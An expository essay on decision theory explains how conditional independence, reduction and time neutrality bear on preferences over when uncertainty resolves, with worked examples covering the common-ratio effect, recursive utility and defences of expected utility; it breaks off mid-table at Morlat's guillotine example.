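# Conditional independence and preferences over when uncertainty resolves

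## Compound lotteries and the axioms in dispute

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of prizes with their probabilities. A compound lottery pays out tickets for further lotteries, so the player holds a ticket for a while between the first draw and the second. Similarly, a job applicant who is invited to interview has better odds of getting the job but must wait for the final decision. A compound lottery therefore determines both how likely each prize is and when the player finds out the result.

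Expected utility theory has been the standard account of choice under risk since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in the 1940s. It values a lottery by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability, so the date when a person learns the outcome makes no difference. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for the preferences of a person who does care about that date, and economists have since used these preferences in models of asset prices, precautionary saving and business cycles. Several rival theories followed, which differ mainly in which of a few axioms they keep. The main dispute is over conditional independence, under which a person's ranking of two lotteries on one branch of a compound lottery does not depend on what the other branches hold.

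Some reasons for wanting early news are undisputed. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a worker who may get a promotion and a large raise some years from now. If she can save or borrow, hearing the decision today lets her adjust her spending today, and any theory can explain why she wants to hear it. It is harder to explain why a worker who can neither save nor borrow would still want to know. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, give the example of a doctoral student about to leave for a prepaid month in France. The examiners have marked his papers but not published the results, and he can learn his grade before or after the trip. Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in preferring either time or in being indifferent.

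### Tickets, and two places to mix them

Lowercase letters p, q and r stand for single-stage lotteries over sums of money, including those that give one sum for certain. For any probability λ, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q is the single-stage lottery that gives each prize x with probability λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

T(p) stands for a sure ticket for p, meaning that nothing happens at the first stage and p runs at the second. P, Q and R stand for any two-stage lotteries, each a mixture of tickets. ≽, ≻ and ∼ mean "at least as good as", "better than" and "exactly as good as". Apart from the letter T, this notation is close to that of Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*. The picture of tickets comes from Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*.

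In a two-stage lottery, a coin can be tossed at either stage. In 0.5T(p) + 0.5T(q), the toss happens at the first stage, so the person knows between the stages whether she holds p or q. In T(0.5p + 0.5q), it happens at the second stage along with everything else, and she learns nothing until then. The two lotteries are different objects, even though their final odds are the same. This difference is easy to miss because, as Chew and Epstein point out, textbook explanations of expected utility often call an ordinary mixture a "two-stage lottery" when the formal theory has no stages.

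Three lotteries serve as a reference throughout. Each gives an even chance of 100 or 0, and all three pay on the same day, after the second stage.

- Early resolution is 0.5T(100) + 0.5T(0). A coin falls today and the person knows at once what she will receive. The second stage is a formality.
- Late resolution is T(h), where h is the even chance itself. Nothing happens today and the coin falls tomorrow.
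- Gradual resolution is 0.5T(g) + 0.5T(b), where g gives a 0.8 chance of 100 and b a 0.2 chance. Today's coin moves her chances from one half up to 0.8 or down to 0.2, and tomorrow's draw does the rest. The final chance of 100 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is one half again.

### Four axioms

Conditional independence is the requirement that, for all tickets T(p) and T(q), every two-stage lottery R and every λ above 0 and below 1,

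T(p) ≽ T(q) if and only if λT(p) + (1 − λ)R ≽ λT(q) + (1 − λ)R.

The two compound lotteries on the right differ on only one branch, and the person ranks them as she would rank the two tickets by themselves, whatever R contains. If she prefers 70 for sure to a ticket for g, she also prefers to have 70 in place of that ticket on the good branch of the gradual lottery, whatever is on the bad branch. A continuation is what remains to happen once she has reached a branch. This axiom lets her value continuations one at a time, working from the last stage back to the first.

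Stage independence is the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, restricted to mixtures that all happen at one stage. At the first stage it reads

P ≽ Q if and only if λP + (1 − λ)R ≽ λQ + (1 − λ)R,

and at the second stage

T(p) ≽ T(q) if and only if T(λp + (1 − λ)r) ≽ T(λq + (1 − λ)r).

The formula for first-stage independence looks almost the same as the one for conditional independence, but it applies to any two-stage lotteries P and Q, whereas conditional independence compares only sure tickets. Suppose a person prefers T(40) to the early coin toss for 100. Under first-stage independence, she must keep that ranking after both are mixed, at the first stage, with a large chance of T(0). Conditional independence allows her to reverse it, because the early coin toss is a mixture of two tickets. First-stage independence therefore implies conditional independence, but the converse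 is false. Second-stage independence is a separate condition, since all its mixing happens inside one ticket.

For reduction, let ρ(Q) be the single-stage lottery with the same final odds as Q, found by multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the paths that lead to the same prize. Reduction requires

Q ∼ T(ρ(Q)) for every Q.

Under reduction, only the final odds matter, so the early, late and gradual lotteries over 100 and 0 are equally good. The axiom is less obvious when people queue for a lottery. Suppose ten people draw in turn from an urn of ten balls, one of which wins. The fourth person has a 7 in 10 chance that the winning ball is still there, and then a 1 in 7 chance of drawing it, so her overall chance is 1 in 10, the same as everyone else's. Yet in *All probabilities are equal, but some probabilities are more equal than others*, Letsou, Naeh and Segal collect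 ancient and modern stories in which people care about their place in such a line. They use a model without reduction, in which the first and last places are best under a condition that also produces the choice pattern in the running example below.

Time neutrality is a smaller demand:

T(p) ∼ p(x)T(x) + p(y)T(y) + …, with one term for each prize of p.

Under time neutrality, resolving all the uncertainty at the first stage is as good as resolving it all at the second. Early and late resolution of the coin toss for 100 are then equally good, but the axiom does not restrict how a person ranks the gradual version. Reduction implies time neutrality, but a person can accept time neutrality and still dislike (or enjoy) news that comes in pieces. Dillenberger illustrates the difference between the two attitudes with a student who is anxious to have her exam grade as soon as possible, which violates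 time neutrality. She would still rather wait for the grade than hear the marks question by question.

### Names for the same condition

Segal calls conditional independence "compound independence" and notes that it is also known as the certainty equivalent mechanism. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as a given lottery. Dillenberger calls conditional independence "recursivity", and the formula above is his.

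Chew and Epstein call this condition consistency, and their version assumes more. They use two utility functions, one for each date. The person ranks continuation m above m′ at the later date exactly when, at the earlier date, she ranks a programme that leads to m with probability α above an otherwise identical programme that leads to m′. Otherwise, they argue, with probability α she would regret at the later date what she chose at the earlier one. They insist that consistency is not the independence axiom, because independence concerns a single utility function and consistency relates two. Dillenberger's formula has only one preference relation, which the person holds before anything happens. To get their condition from his, we must also assume that when she reaches a branch, she still ranks the tickets as she did when she compared them by themselves. Chew and Epstein (1990) make that assumption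 explicit in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework with an Application to Consumption-Savings*, where they use "recursivity" and "intertemporal consistency" interchangeably. They assume a person who acts at each date as though time began anew, so that the branches she did not reach no longer affect her.

Two labels are easy to misread. The "timing indifference" of the 1989 paper sounds like time neutrality, but it applies to any pair of continuations, risky ones included, and so it corresponds to reduction. And some authors may use "conditional independence" itself for stage independence with the past held fixed: take the history as given, mix only what is still to come, and require the ordinary independence axiom there. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, has a condition of that shape under the name of weak independence. His lotteries pay out in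 two sources, which can be today's consumption and tomorrow's, and if the lottery in one source stays the same then independence holds for mixtures in the other. That restricts how a person ranks mixtures within one source. It does not link her ranking of two tickets on their own to her ranking of the same tickets on a branch, which is what the term means here. (Probability theory has a conditional independence too, a relation among random variables that has nothing to do with preference.)

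### A running example

Consider two choices, with sums in any currency:

- A is 3,000 for sure, and B is a 0.8 chance of 4,000.
- C is a 0.25 chance of 3,000, and D is a 0.2 chance of 4,000.

In all four options, anyone who doesn't win the prize gets nothing. Dividing the chances of winning in A and B by four gives C and D, respectively. Dillenberger reports that most people choose A over B but D over C. Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect because the ratio between the chances of winning is the same in both pairs.

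Expected utility cannot accommodate both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, preferring A to B means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8u(4,000). Preferring D to C means that 0.2u(4,000) is greater than 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

So far everything happens in one stage, and all one can conclude is that the person has broken the independence axiom. Staging the second choice brings out two assumptions inside it. Let a first draw give a 0.25 chance of a ticket for A, and otherwise nothing. Call this C′, and let D′ be the same with a ticket for B:

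C′ = 0.25T(A) + 0.75T(0)

D′ = 0.25T(B) + 0.75T(0)

Now take someone who prefers A to B and D to C.

1. C′ and D′ differ only on the branch that holds A or B. She prefers A to B, so by conditional independence C′ ≻ D′.
2. C′ gives 3,000 with probability 0.25, the same odds as C. D′ gives 4,000 with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same odds as D. By reduction C′ ∼ T(C) and D′ ∼ T(D).
3. Put together, T(C) ≻ T(D). But she prefers D to C.

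Unless her preferences are intransitive, she has to give up conditional independence or reduction. If she keeps reduction, she ranks D′ above C′, so she prefers B to A on a branch of a compound lottery but A to B when offered the two outright. If she keeps conditional independence, she ranks C′ above D′, so at least one of these staged lotteries is better or worse to her than its one-stage counterpart. If she also accepts time neutrality, the only such lottery is D′. A has no risk left in it, so the first draw settles C′ completely. C′ is therefore just C with early resolution, and under time neutrality the two are equally good. D′ is the only one of the four lotteries that resolves gradually, and she must find it worse than D.

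The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Segal shows that reduction and compound independence, together with continuity (small changes in a lottery do not make its value jump), imply expected utility, while each of the two axioms alone is compatible with any preference over single-stage lotteries. We therefore cannot tell from people's choice of A and D which axiom they have given up. Finding out requires a choice that involves the staged lotteries. Letsou and colleagues describe the alternatives as two ways to simplify a compound lottery, multiplying out the probabilities or replacing each ticket with its certainty equivalent. A person is indifferent between the two only under expected utility.

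### Who keeps what

Someone who gives up conditional independence but keeps reduction must also give up stage independence. Under reduction, a first-stage mixture is as good as the second-stage mixture with the same odds, so conditional independence and both forms of stage independence are equivalent.

In 1990, Chew and Epstein had to choose between recursivity and an axiom they call ordinal dominance, which they liken to reduction. They weakened recursivity, remarking that they knew of no evidence bearing directly on the choice. Kubler, Selden and Wei, in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, describe the same conflict in models of saving and investment, where standard preferences cannot in general combine consistency over time, indifference to timing, and separate attitudes to time and to risk. Dillenberger and Raymond study people who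 get utility from their beliefs at each date, a class of preferences that only partly overlaps with the recursive ones. Ergin and Sarver attribute a preference for early news to a plan or action that the observer cannot see.

In the table, dropping an axiom means no longer requiring it to hold in every case. In models with consumption at several dates, each prize is a whole consumption plan.

| Position | Keeps | Drops | Works |
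|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | All four axioms | None | Von Neumann and Morgenstern |
| Kreps–Porteus preferences | Conditional independence; independence at each stage | Reduction; time neutrality | Kreps and Porteus |
| Recursive non-expected utility | Conditional independence; for Dillenberger, time neutrality as well | Reduction; stage independence | Segal; Dillenberger |
| Reduction without conditional independence | Reduction; time neutrality | Conditional independence; stage independence | Chew and Epstein in 1990; Kubler and colleagues |
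| Utility from beliefs | Weaker forms of independence | Reduction; conditional independence, outside the overlap with recursive preferences | Dillenberger and Raymond |
| Hidden plans | First-stage independence, and so conditional independence | Reduction; time neutrality; second-stage independence | Ergin and Sarver |

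## How conditional independence produces a recursive valuation

Take a two-stage lottery with n branches,

Q = λ₁T(p₁) + λ₂T(p₂) + … + λₙT(pₙ),

whose probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Suppose a person can already put a price on each ticket by itself. Under conditional independence, those prices and the first-stage probabilities are all she needs in order to value Q.

The prices are certainty equivalents, which exist under three mild assumptions: she prefers more money to less, her preferences are continuous, and she finds a ticket no worse than getting its lowest prize for sure and no better than getting its highest for sure. There is then exactly one sure sum, between the lowest and highest prizes inclusive, that she finds as good as the ticket. Call that sum e(p), so that T(p) ∼ T(e(p)), and write e₁ for e(p₁), e₂ for e(p₂) and so on.

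### Replacing the branches one at a time

1. Separate the first branch from the rest: Q = λ₁T(p₁) + (1 − λ₁)R. Here R holds the other branches, with their probabilities divided by 1 − λ₁ so that they add up to one.
2. She is indifferent between T(p₁) and T(e₁). Conditional independence carries the indifference over to the compound lottery, so Q ∼ λ₁T(e₁) + (1 − λ₁)R.
3. Do the same with the second branch. What surrounds it is no longer what surrounded it in Q, because the first branch now holds the sure sum e₁ instead of a ticket for p₁. The replacement still works, because the axiom holds whatever is on the other branches.
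4. Carry on to the last branch. Since indifference is transitive, Q ∼ λ₁T(e₁) + λ₂T(e₂) + … + λₙT(eₙ).

The lottery at the end of step 4 resolves early, since every ticket in it pays a sure sum. Its value depends only on the probabilities λ and the sums e. Two tickets with the same certainty equivalent are therefore interchangeable on any branch, however different their odds, and the chance of getting rich on another branch cannot lower the value the person places on a ticket.

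In the gradual lottery, the good branch holds g, a 0.8 chance of 100, and the bad branch holds b, a 0.2 chance of 100. Suppose she values late-resolving lotteries by expected utility, and her utility is the square root of the prize. Then g has expected utility 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as 64 for sure, and b has expected utility 2, the same as 4 for sure. So the gradual lottery is as good to her as a coin toss today for 64 or 4. How much she values that toss depends on her preferences over lotteries that resolve today, which we can't infer from her ranking of late-resolving lotteries.

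### Two preferences, chosen separately

The recursion uses two rankings, each of which amounts to a preference over ordinary single-stage lotteries. The ranking of sure tickets T(p), where all the risk is in the second stage, gives the certainty equivalents. The ranking of lotteries that resolve at the first stage orders the results of step 4.

Conditional independence does not require the two preferences to be related. They can be any continuous preferences over single-stage lotteries under which moving probability to a larger prize is always an improvement. The axiom holds when one is used to find the certainty equivalents and the other to rank the resulting lotteries. If T(p) is better than T(q), then e(p) is greater than e(q), and putting the larger amount on one branch improves the compound lottery, whatever is on the other branches.

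The table gives the sure sum that is as good as each of the three reference lotteries, for three pairs of rules. The "double-weight" rule averages the two prizes but counts the chance of the smaller one twice. It values g at 100 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 66.7.

| First-stage rule | Second-stage rule | Early | Gradual | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, √x | Expected utility, √x | 25 | 25 | 25 |
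| Expected utility, x | Expected utility, √x | 50 | 34 | 25 |
| Double-weight | Double-weight | 33.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 |

If a person uses the same expected utility at both stages, only the final odds matter to her, so reduction holds. If her utility function differs between the stages, she has Kreps–Porteus preferences, and in this case she likes early news. If she uses the same non-expected utility at both stages, she has no preference between early and late news but dislikes news that comes in pieces. Segal derived this last form, and Dillenberger adopted it. It follows from time neutrality, which makes her preferences the same at both stages.

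The double-weight rule also reproduces the common-ratio effect. Under this rule, A is worth 3,000 and B about 2,667, but C is worth about 429 and D about 444. When the choice between C and D comes in stages, C′ is still worth 429. D′ is worth only 381, because the person first replaces B with 2,667 and then values a quarter chance of that amount. She therefore ranks C′ above D′, as conditional independence requires.

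The valuation works the same way for a lottery with more stages, starting from the last stage. If conditional independence holds at every stage, the decision maker can have a separate preference at each one.

### Consumption at several dates

So far nobody has received anything until the end. If the person also consumes along the way, each branch holds a whole plan for the future, and she has today's consumption to take into account. The usual recursion is

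Vₜ = W(cₜ, μ(Vₜ₊₁)),

where cₜ is consumption at date t and Vₜ₊₁ is tomorrow's value, which is uncertain today. The function μ gives its certainty equivalent, in units of value instead of money. The function W, the time aggregator, combines the result with current consumption. A person's willingness to shift consumption between dates is thus a property of W, and her attitude to risk a property of μ.

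Conditional independence justifies replacing tomorrow's plans by their values. The rest of the formula needs further assumptions:

- Continuity ensures that certainty equivalents exist and that values do not jump after a small change in a plan.
- Monotonicity means that a better continuation on one branch makes the whole plan better. A person who plans for the best continuation on each branch then has no reason to change the plan when she gets there.
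- If unrealised branches have no influence, each continuation has a value that she can work out without knowing the rest of the tree.
- Stationarity allows the same W and μ at every date. Without it there can still be a recursion, but its functions change as time passes.

In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) define stationarity to mean that the ranking of two plans does not change when both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same consumption. In their version, information is delayed along with consumption, so the axiom also concerns the timing of information.

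They also examine a much stronger form of monotonicity, which a recursion does not need. Suppose that, on every possible path of shocks, the person would find one plan's consumption stream at least as good as another's if both streams were certain. Their axiom requires the person to find the first plan at least as good overall. In their setting, where W adds the utility of current consumption to a discounted μ, this forces μ to be translation invariant, meaning that if every possible value rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. The square-root rule is not translation invariant. It values an even chance of 64 or 0 at 16, but if both outcomes rise by 36, it values the new gamble at 64, not 52.

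With this stronger axiom, the person can also value a plan all at once, by adding up discounted utility along each path and taking a single certainty equivalent over all the paths. Marinacci and colleagues derive an equation that the all-at-once and step-by-step valuations must satisfy together. For ordinary averages, the equation is the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of tomorrow's averages equals today's average. They propose using the equation to test consistency, by measuring a person's all-at-once valuation and checking whether any step-by-step valuation fits it.

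### Separate branches, connected dates

Unlike the branches of a lottery, of which only one happens, all the dates of a plan happen, so what a person consumes on one date can affect what she prefers on another. For example, she may prefer meat to fish tomorrow because she is having fish today. Conditional independence does not rule out this preference, because no chance is involved. But her ranking of tomorrow's dinners then depends on today's dinner, so there is no single ranking to use as an input to W.

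To write W as a function of current consumption and future value, we need a separate assumption that the ranking of future plans does not depend on current consumption. Becker and Boyd call this weak separability between present and future. It is weaker than the usual assumption that utility is a discounted sum across dates, and it allows a person's impatience to depend on her path of consumption.

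Adding up utility across both dates and states has a drawback. *Recursive utility and preferences for information* (Skiadas, 1998) illustrates it with an example adapted from Duffie and Epstein. One lottery pays $100 for each head in ten years of daily coin tosses. Another depends on a single toss, paying $100 every day for ten years on heads and nothing on tails. Most people would find the first less risky. But on any given day both lotteries give an even chance of $100, so a utility that adds up across dates and states must assign them the same value.

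A recursion can assign different values to daily coins and a single coin even if the person simply adds up consumption when there is no risk. In a two-day version of the example, she applies the square-root rule at each toss. The second day's coin is worth 25 to her before it is tossed. With daily coins, she has 125 after a first head and 25 after a first tail, and an even chance of each is worth about 65. With a single coin, she gets 200 or nothing, which is worth 50. Tossing both daily coins on the first day, with the payments still a day apart, raises the value to about 73. She dislikes putting all her risk on one coin and likes early news, although her formula has no separate term for either attitude.

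### A recursion from time consistency alone

Donaldson and Johnsen (1985), in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*, derive a recursion without using probabilities. They consider plans that specify what a person consumes at each date in each state of the world. Time consistency requires that, once a state occurs, she still prefers the continuation she preferred in advance. It is the counterpart, for such plans, of the consistency that Chew and Epstein require.

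For two dates and S possible states tomorrow, Cass (2008), in *Utility-Based Utility*, writes the recursion as

u(x) = v₀(x₀, v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂), …, v_S(x_S)).

Here x₀ is consumption today, x₁ is consumption tomorrow if state 1 occurs, and v₁ is the person's utility in that state. Cass credits Donaldson and Johnsen with showing, under strict monotonicity, that time consistency holds exactly when preferences have this kind of form. Their version also lets tomorrow's utilities depend on today's consumption. Cass leaves out this dependence because it "smacks of choosing which habits to form".

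The reasoning resembles the branch-by-branch replacement. If two continuations are equally good to the person once state 1 has occurred, exchanging them cannot change today's utility. Today's utility therefore depends on x₁ only through the number v₁(x₁). The function v₀ can combine the state utilities in any increasing way, and expected utility is the special case in which it adds them with fixed weights. The theorem thus shows that consistent planning does not require expected utility, although Cass thought people commonly believed that it did.

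These plans leave out the timing of news. In the coin example, tossing a coin each day and tossing all the coins at the start give the same payments in the same states, so they count as one plan. Skiadas adds timing by pairing each plan with a schedule of what the person will know at each date. He again obtains a recursion in current consumption and future value. The function that combines future values can be an average or something else, such as the worst case. Donaldson and Johnsen had conjectured that the Kreps–Porteus analysis of timing would have a counterpart in their setting, and Skiadas confirmed it.

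### Remembering what happened

A continuation includes neither past consumption nor unrealised branches, but a recursion can handle dependence on past consumption far more easily than dependence on unrealised branches. Chew and Epstein let utility at the second date depend on consumption at the first, but not on alternatives that did not happen. In a model with learning, Marinacci and colleagues let μ depend on past shocks, which change the person's beliefs about the next shock, and keep her tastes fixed.

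*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows tastes and attitudes to risk to depend on everything that has happened so far, so both W and μ take the person's history as an additional input. There are finitely many dates and states, and the person can compare a plan after one history with a plan after another. Dynamic consistency reduces each future plan to a list of next-period values, one for each state. A separability axiom makes the ranking of these lists independent of current consumption, so μ can be applied before W.

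A person with expensive habits may not gain from eating better today if it makes tomorrow's ordinary dinner disappointing. Haskell therefore uses a weaker monotonicity condition, which requires only that more consumption today is better when tomorrow's values stay the same. Keeping those values the same may mean compensating her with better dinners tomorrow.

A complete history soon becomes unmanageable, so Haskell asks how much of it a person has to remember. He groups two histories together if they end in the same physical state, give every future plan the same value, and stay in the same group after any further step they share. For example, if only an accumulated level of habit matters, all histories that lead to the same level and the same physical state can go into one group. He proves that this is the smallest memory that supports the recursion, because any other summary that works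 must keep at least these distinctions.

### When there is no last date

With a last date, a person can start there and work backwards, and each step gives one answer. Without one, the recursion becomes an equation that must hold at every date, and it may have several solutions or none. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, give conditions for each case. Their main equation is

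Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^r + β μ(Vₜ₊₁)^r]^(1/r),

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the person shifts consumption between dates, is 1/(1 − r). Epstein–Zin preferences, the most common version in finance, take μ to be the average of Vₜ₊₁ raised to a power s, with the root 1/s taken afterwards.

Even without risk, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose consumption is 1 at every date and β and r are both one half. A constant value of 1 solves the equation, but so does the sequence 4, 9, 25, 81 and so on. Each value in the sequence satisfies the equation given the next one, and because there is no last date, the person never finds out that the promised value doesn't arrive. Montrucchio and Stanca therefore look for solutions that always stay between two fixed multiples of consumption, which excludes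 the growing sequence.

Whether such a solution exists depends on growth, measured as the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption divided by current consumption. If the elasticity is above one, this ratio must stay below β^(−1/r) by some margin, so consumption must not grow too fast. With β and r both equal to one half, the limit is a fourfold increase each period, and there is no solution if the ratio is always at or above the limit. If the elasticity is below one, there may be no solution when consumption grows too slowly.

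The uniqueness proof assumes that μ is concave over pairs of prospects in which one is at least as good as the other in every state, which is a form of aversion to uncertainty. For elasticities above one, the growth ratio must also be bounded away from zero. Under these conditions, applying the recursion repeatedly converges to the same solution from any starting guess within fixed multiples of consumption.

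These limits can be close to the numbers economists use. In the Mehra–Prescott model of consumption growth, a standard test case in finance, Montrucchio and Stanca find exactly one such solution throughout the parameter range they check. But for some parameters in that range, raising consumption growth rates by about 5% leaves the equation without a solution when the elasticity is high, and lowering them by about 3% does so when it is low.

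When the elasticity is exactly one, the equation can have several solutions in a model with rare economic disasters, even among solutions that equal current consumption multiplied by a function of the state of the economy. Two economists who agree on every parameter could then disagree about which policy is better for welfare because they picked different solutions.

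## Keep conditional independence and reduction: timing cannot matter

Under conditional independence, a person may use one rule for risks that resolve at the first stage and another for risks that resolve at the second. If she also accepts reduction, both rules must be expected utility with the same utility function, and she cannot care when she learns the outcome. Supporters of expected utility are content with this result because they consider both axioms sensible.

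### Only one branch happens

The best-known defence of independence is in Samuelson's *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). As Selden's *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence* (2013) summarises it, a coin can come up heads or tails but not both. Suppose a person is indifferent between two tickets, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets one of them or a third ticket. She has no reason to care which of the two is paired with the third, because she will never hold the third ticket together with either of them.

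Ordinary goods, by contrast, can complement each other. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, give the example of left shoes, which are worth more to someone who has more right shoes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already remarked that the alternatives in a lottery cannot complement each other because they are mutually exclusive. They never stated independence as an axiom, though the axiom now carries their name. Fishburn and Wakker explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of individual lotteries, which only makes sense if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950.

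Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes Samuelson as a severe critic of the theory at first. A post based on Moscati's article, *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), credits his conversion to one sentence in a 1950 letter from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage wrote that if action II never has a worse consequence than action I, and has a better one in some possible event, then any sane person prefers II. In Fishburn and Wakker's account, Savage first won him over by arguing that a bookmaker could profit from anyone who violates the axiom. That summer, after brooding over the "magic words" *mutually exclusive*, Samuelson found an argument he thought more convincing.

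How much Savage's sentence proves depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences are sums of money, it requires only that getting more money in some event, and no less in any other, is an improvement. Many critics of expected utility accept this. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak accepts such a dominance principle, although she defends choices that conflict with independence. If a ticket for a further lottery also counts as a consequence, the sentence amounts to conditional independence. Even that does not imply expected utility, because the double-weight rule satisfies conditional independence when applied stage by stage.

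Samuelson's argument has the same limit. It concerns tickets on separate branches, so to extend it to risks without stages we must also assume that only the final odds matter. The argument for this assumption is that a one-in-ten chance of a prize is the same chance however many draws produce it. Early theorists rarely made this argument. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, nearly all of them, with the exception of Samuelson, built reduction into their mathematics by treating a mixture of two lotteries as the single-stage lottery with the multiplied-out odds.

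### From two axioms to expected utility

Take any single-stage lotteries p, q and r and any λ above 0 and below 1, and suppose that T(p) ≽ T(q).

1. By conditional independence, λT(p) + (1 − λ)T(r) ≽ λT(q) + (1 − λ)T(r).
2. By reduction, the left-hand side is as good as T(λp + (1 − λ)r), and the right-hand side is as good as T(λq + (1 − λ)r).
3. By transitivity, T(λp + (1 − λ)r) ≽ T(λq + (1 − λ)r).

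The steps also work in reverse, because conditional independence is an "if and only if" condition. The result is the ordinary independence axiom for single-stage lotteries. Samuelson's point about exclusive branches supports step 1 but is irrelevant to step 2.

To get from independence to expected utility, we also need continuity and a complete, transitive ranking. Suppose the best prize is 4,000 and the worst is nothing. By continuity, for each prize x there is some chance u(x) of winning 4,000 that the person finds as good as getting x for sure. By independence, she can replace every prize in a lottery p with its equivalent chance of 4,000 without changing how much she values p. She then has a single chance of 4,000, equal to the sum of p(x)u(x) over all the prizes. She prefers a larger chance of the best prize to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by this sum, which is the lottery's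 expected utility.

In the running example, a person who finds 3,000 as good as a 0.85 chance of 4,000 prefers A to B. She must also prefer C to D, because C is as good as a 0.2125 chance of 4,000 and D gives only a 0.2 chance. She therefore cannot show the common-ratio effect.

Both axioms are necessary for this argument. Segal showed that each one alone is consistent with any preference over single-stage lotteries, so we cannot tell from choices between such lotteries which axiom is violated.

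Mongin observes that most theorists blame independence when people's choices violate expected utility. He suggests that their most influential reason may be that alternatives to expected utility are mathematically easier to develop if they keep reduction. That is a reason to work on theories that keep reduction first, but it isn't evidence that people reduce compound lotteries.

Savage combined similar ideas in a setting without stages. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage's sure-thing principle generalises this by saying that a choice between two gambles should depend only on the states of the world in which they pay different amounts.

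With continuity and at least three states that matter, Fishburn and Wakker explain, the principle gives a value of the form V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the payment in state i. This is not yet expected utility, because money may be worth more in some states than in others. Now suppose that the states are equally likely and that only the odds of each payment matter. Swapping the payments in the first two states then makes no difference, so

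V₁(x) + V₂(y) = V₁(y) + V₂(x) for all x and y.

V₁ and V₂ can therefore differ only by a constant. The same holds for every other pair of states, so one utility function works for all of them. Continuity extends the result to states with unequal probabilities.

### Consumption today and tomorrow

Chew and Epstein proved a similar theorem in 1989 for a person who consumes at two dates. Let [c, m] be a programme with sure consumption c today and a lottery m over consumption tomorrow. U₁ is the person's utility today and U₂ her utility tomorrow. Their consistency axiom links the two functions in the way described earlier, so that she does not come to regret today's choice. Timing indifference requires that, for every c, m, m′ and α,

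U₁(α[c, m] + (1 − α)[c, m′]) = U₁([c, αm + (1 − α)m′]).

On the left, a coin toss today determines which lottery she will face tomorrow. On the right, the coin falls tomorrow.

By their Theorem 1, continuity, consistency and timing indifference together imply that, for each level of consumption today, preferences over tomorrow's risks follow expected utility. To prove it, suppose that after consuming c she is indifferent between m and m′, and let r be any third lottery.

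1. By timing indifference, a late mixture of m and r is as good today as an early mixture of m and r.
2. By consistency, that early mixture is as good as an early mixture of m′ and r with the same probabilities.
3. By timing indifference again, the early mixture of m′ and r is as good as the late one.
4. She is therefore indifferent today between the two late mixtures, and by consistency she is indifferent tomorrow as well.

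Mixing with r has preserved her indifference between m and m′, as independence requires, and continuity does the rest.

The theorem does not restrict lotteries over today's consumption, because both axioms hold c fixed. For example, Selden uses a formula for lotteries over two goods, such as wine and milk, that multiplies the average square root of the amount of one good by the average square root of the amount of the other. If the amount of one good is certain, the person has expected utility over the other. But Selden finds two lotteries over both goods that each have a value of 1.125, and when each is mixed evenly with the same third lottery, the values become 0.625 and 0.6125. If the two goods were consumption today and tomorrow, and today's consumption were always positive, this formula would satisfy all three of Chew and Epstein's axioms and still violate independence.

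Adding more dates removes most of that room. With many dates, the theorem applies to every date after the first. Chew and Epstein add that if the model is a snapshot of a longer process, and the same axioms hold at the date before it starts, the theorem covers the first date too. In that case, they conclude from a result of Kreps and Porteus, the person at any date ranks programmes by the expected value of a single utility function over all remaining consumption. For the two-date programmes above,

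U₁ = A(c) + B(c)[αEₘu₂ + (1 − α)Eₘ′u₂],

where B(c) is positive and Eₘu₂ is the average of tomorrow's utility under m, which may depend on c. Today's consumption can add to the value of the future or scale it up or down. Since the formula is linear in tomorrow's expected utility, it gives the same answer whether the coin falls today or tomorrow.

Kreps and Porteus had already given axioms for this form of expected utility over time. Chew and Epstein object that one of those axioms applies the independence axiom directly to some of the lotteries, which biases the analysis against other theories. Theorem 1 derives independence instead of assuming it. This makes the theorem more useful to someone undecided about expected utility, because she can judge consistency and timing indifference separately before learning what they imply.

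Many economists accept timing indifference without noticing. If a model describes a programme only by the probabilities of different consumption streams, early and late resolution are identical in it, so nobody in the model can prefer one to the other. Chew and Epstein's result implies that an economist who uses such a model and wants consistent plans must accept expected utility.

### What expected utility rules out

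Samuelson gave his defence at a 1952 conference in Paris, where the French economic engineer Morlat answered with a grim example, which Mongin reprints. The example has two choices, each between a cautious and a bold option. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
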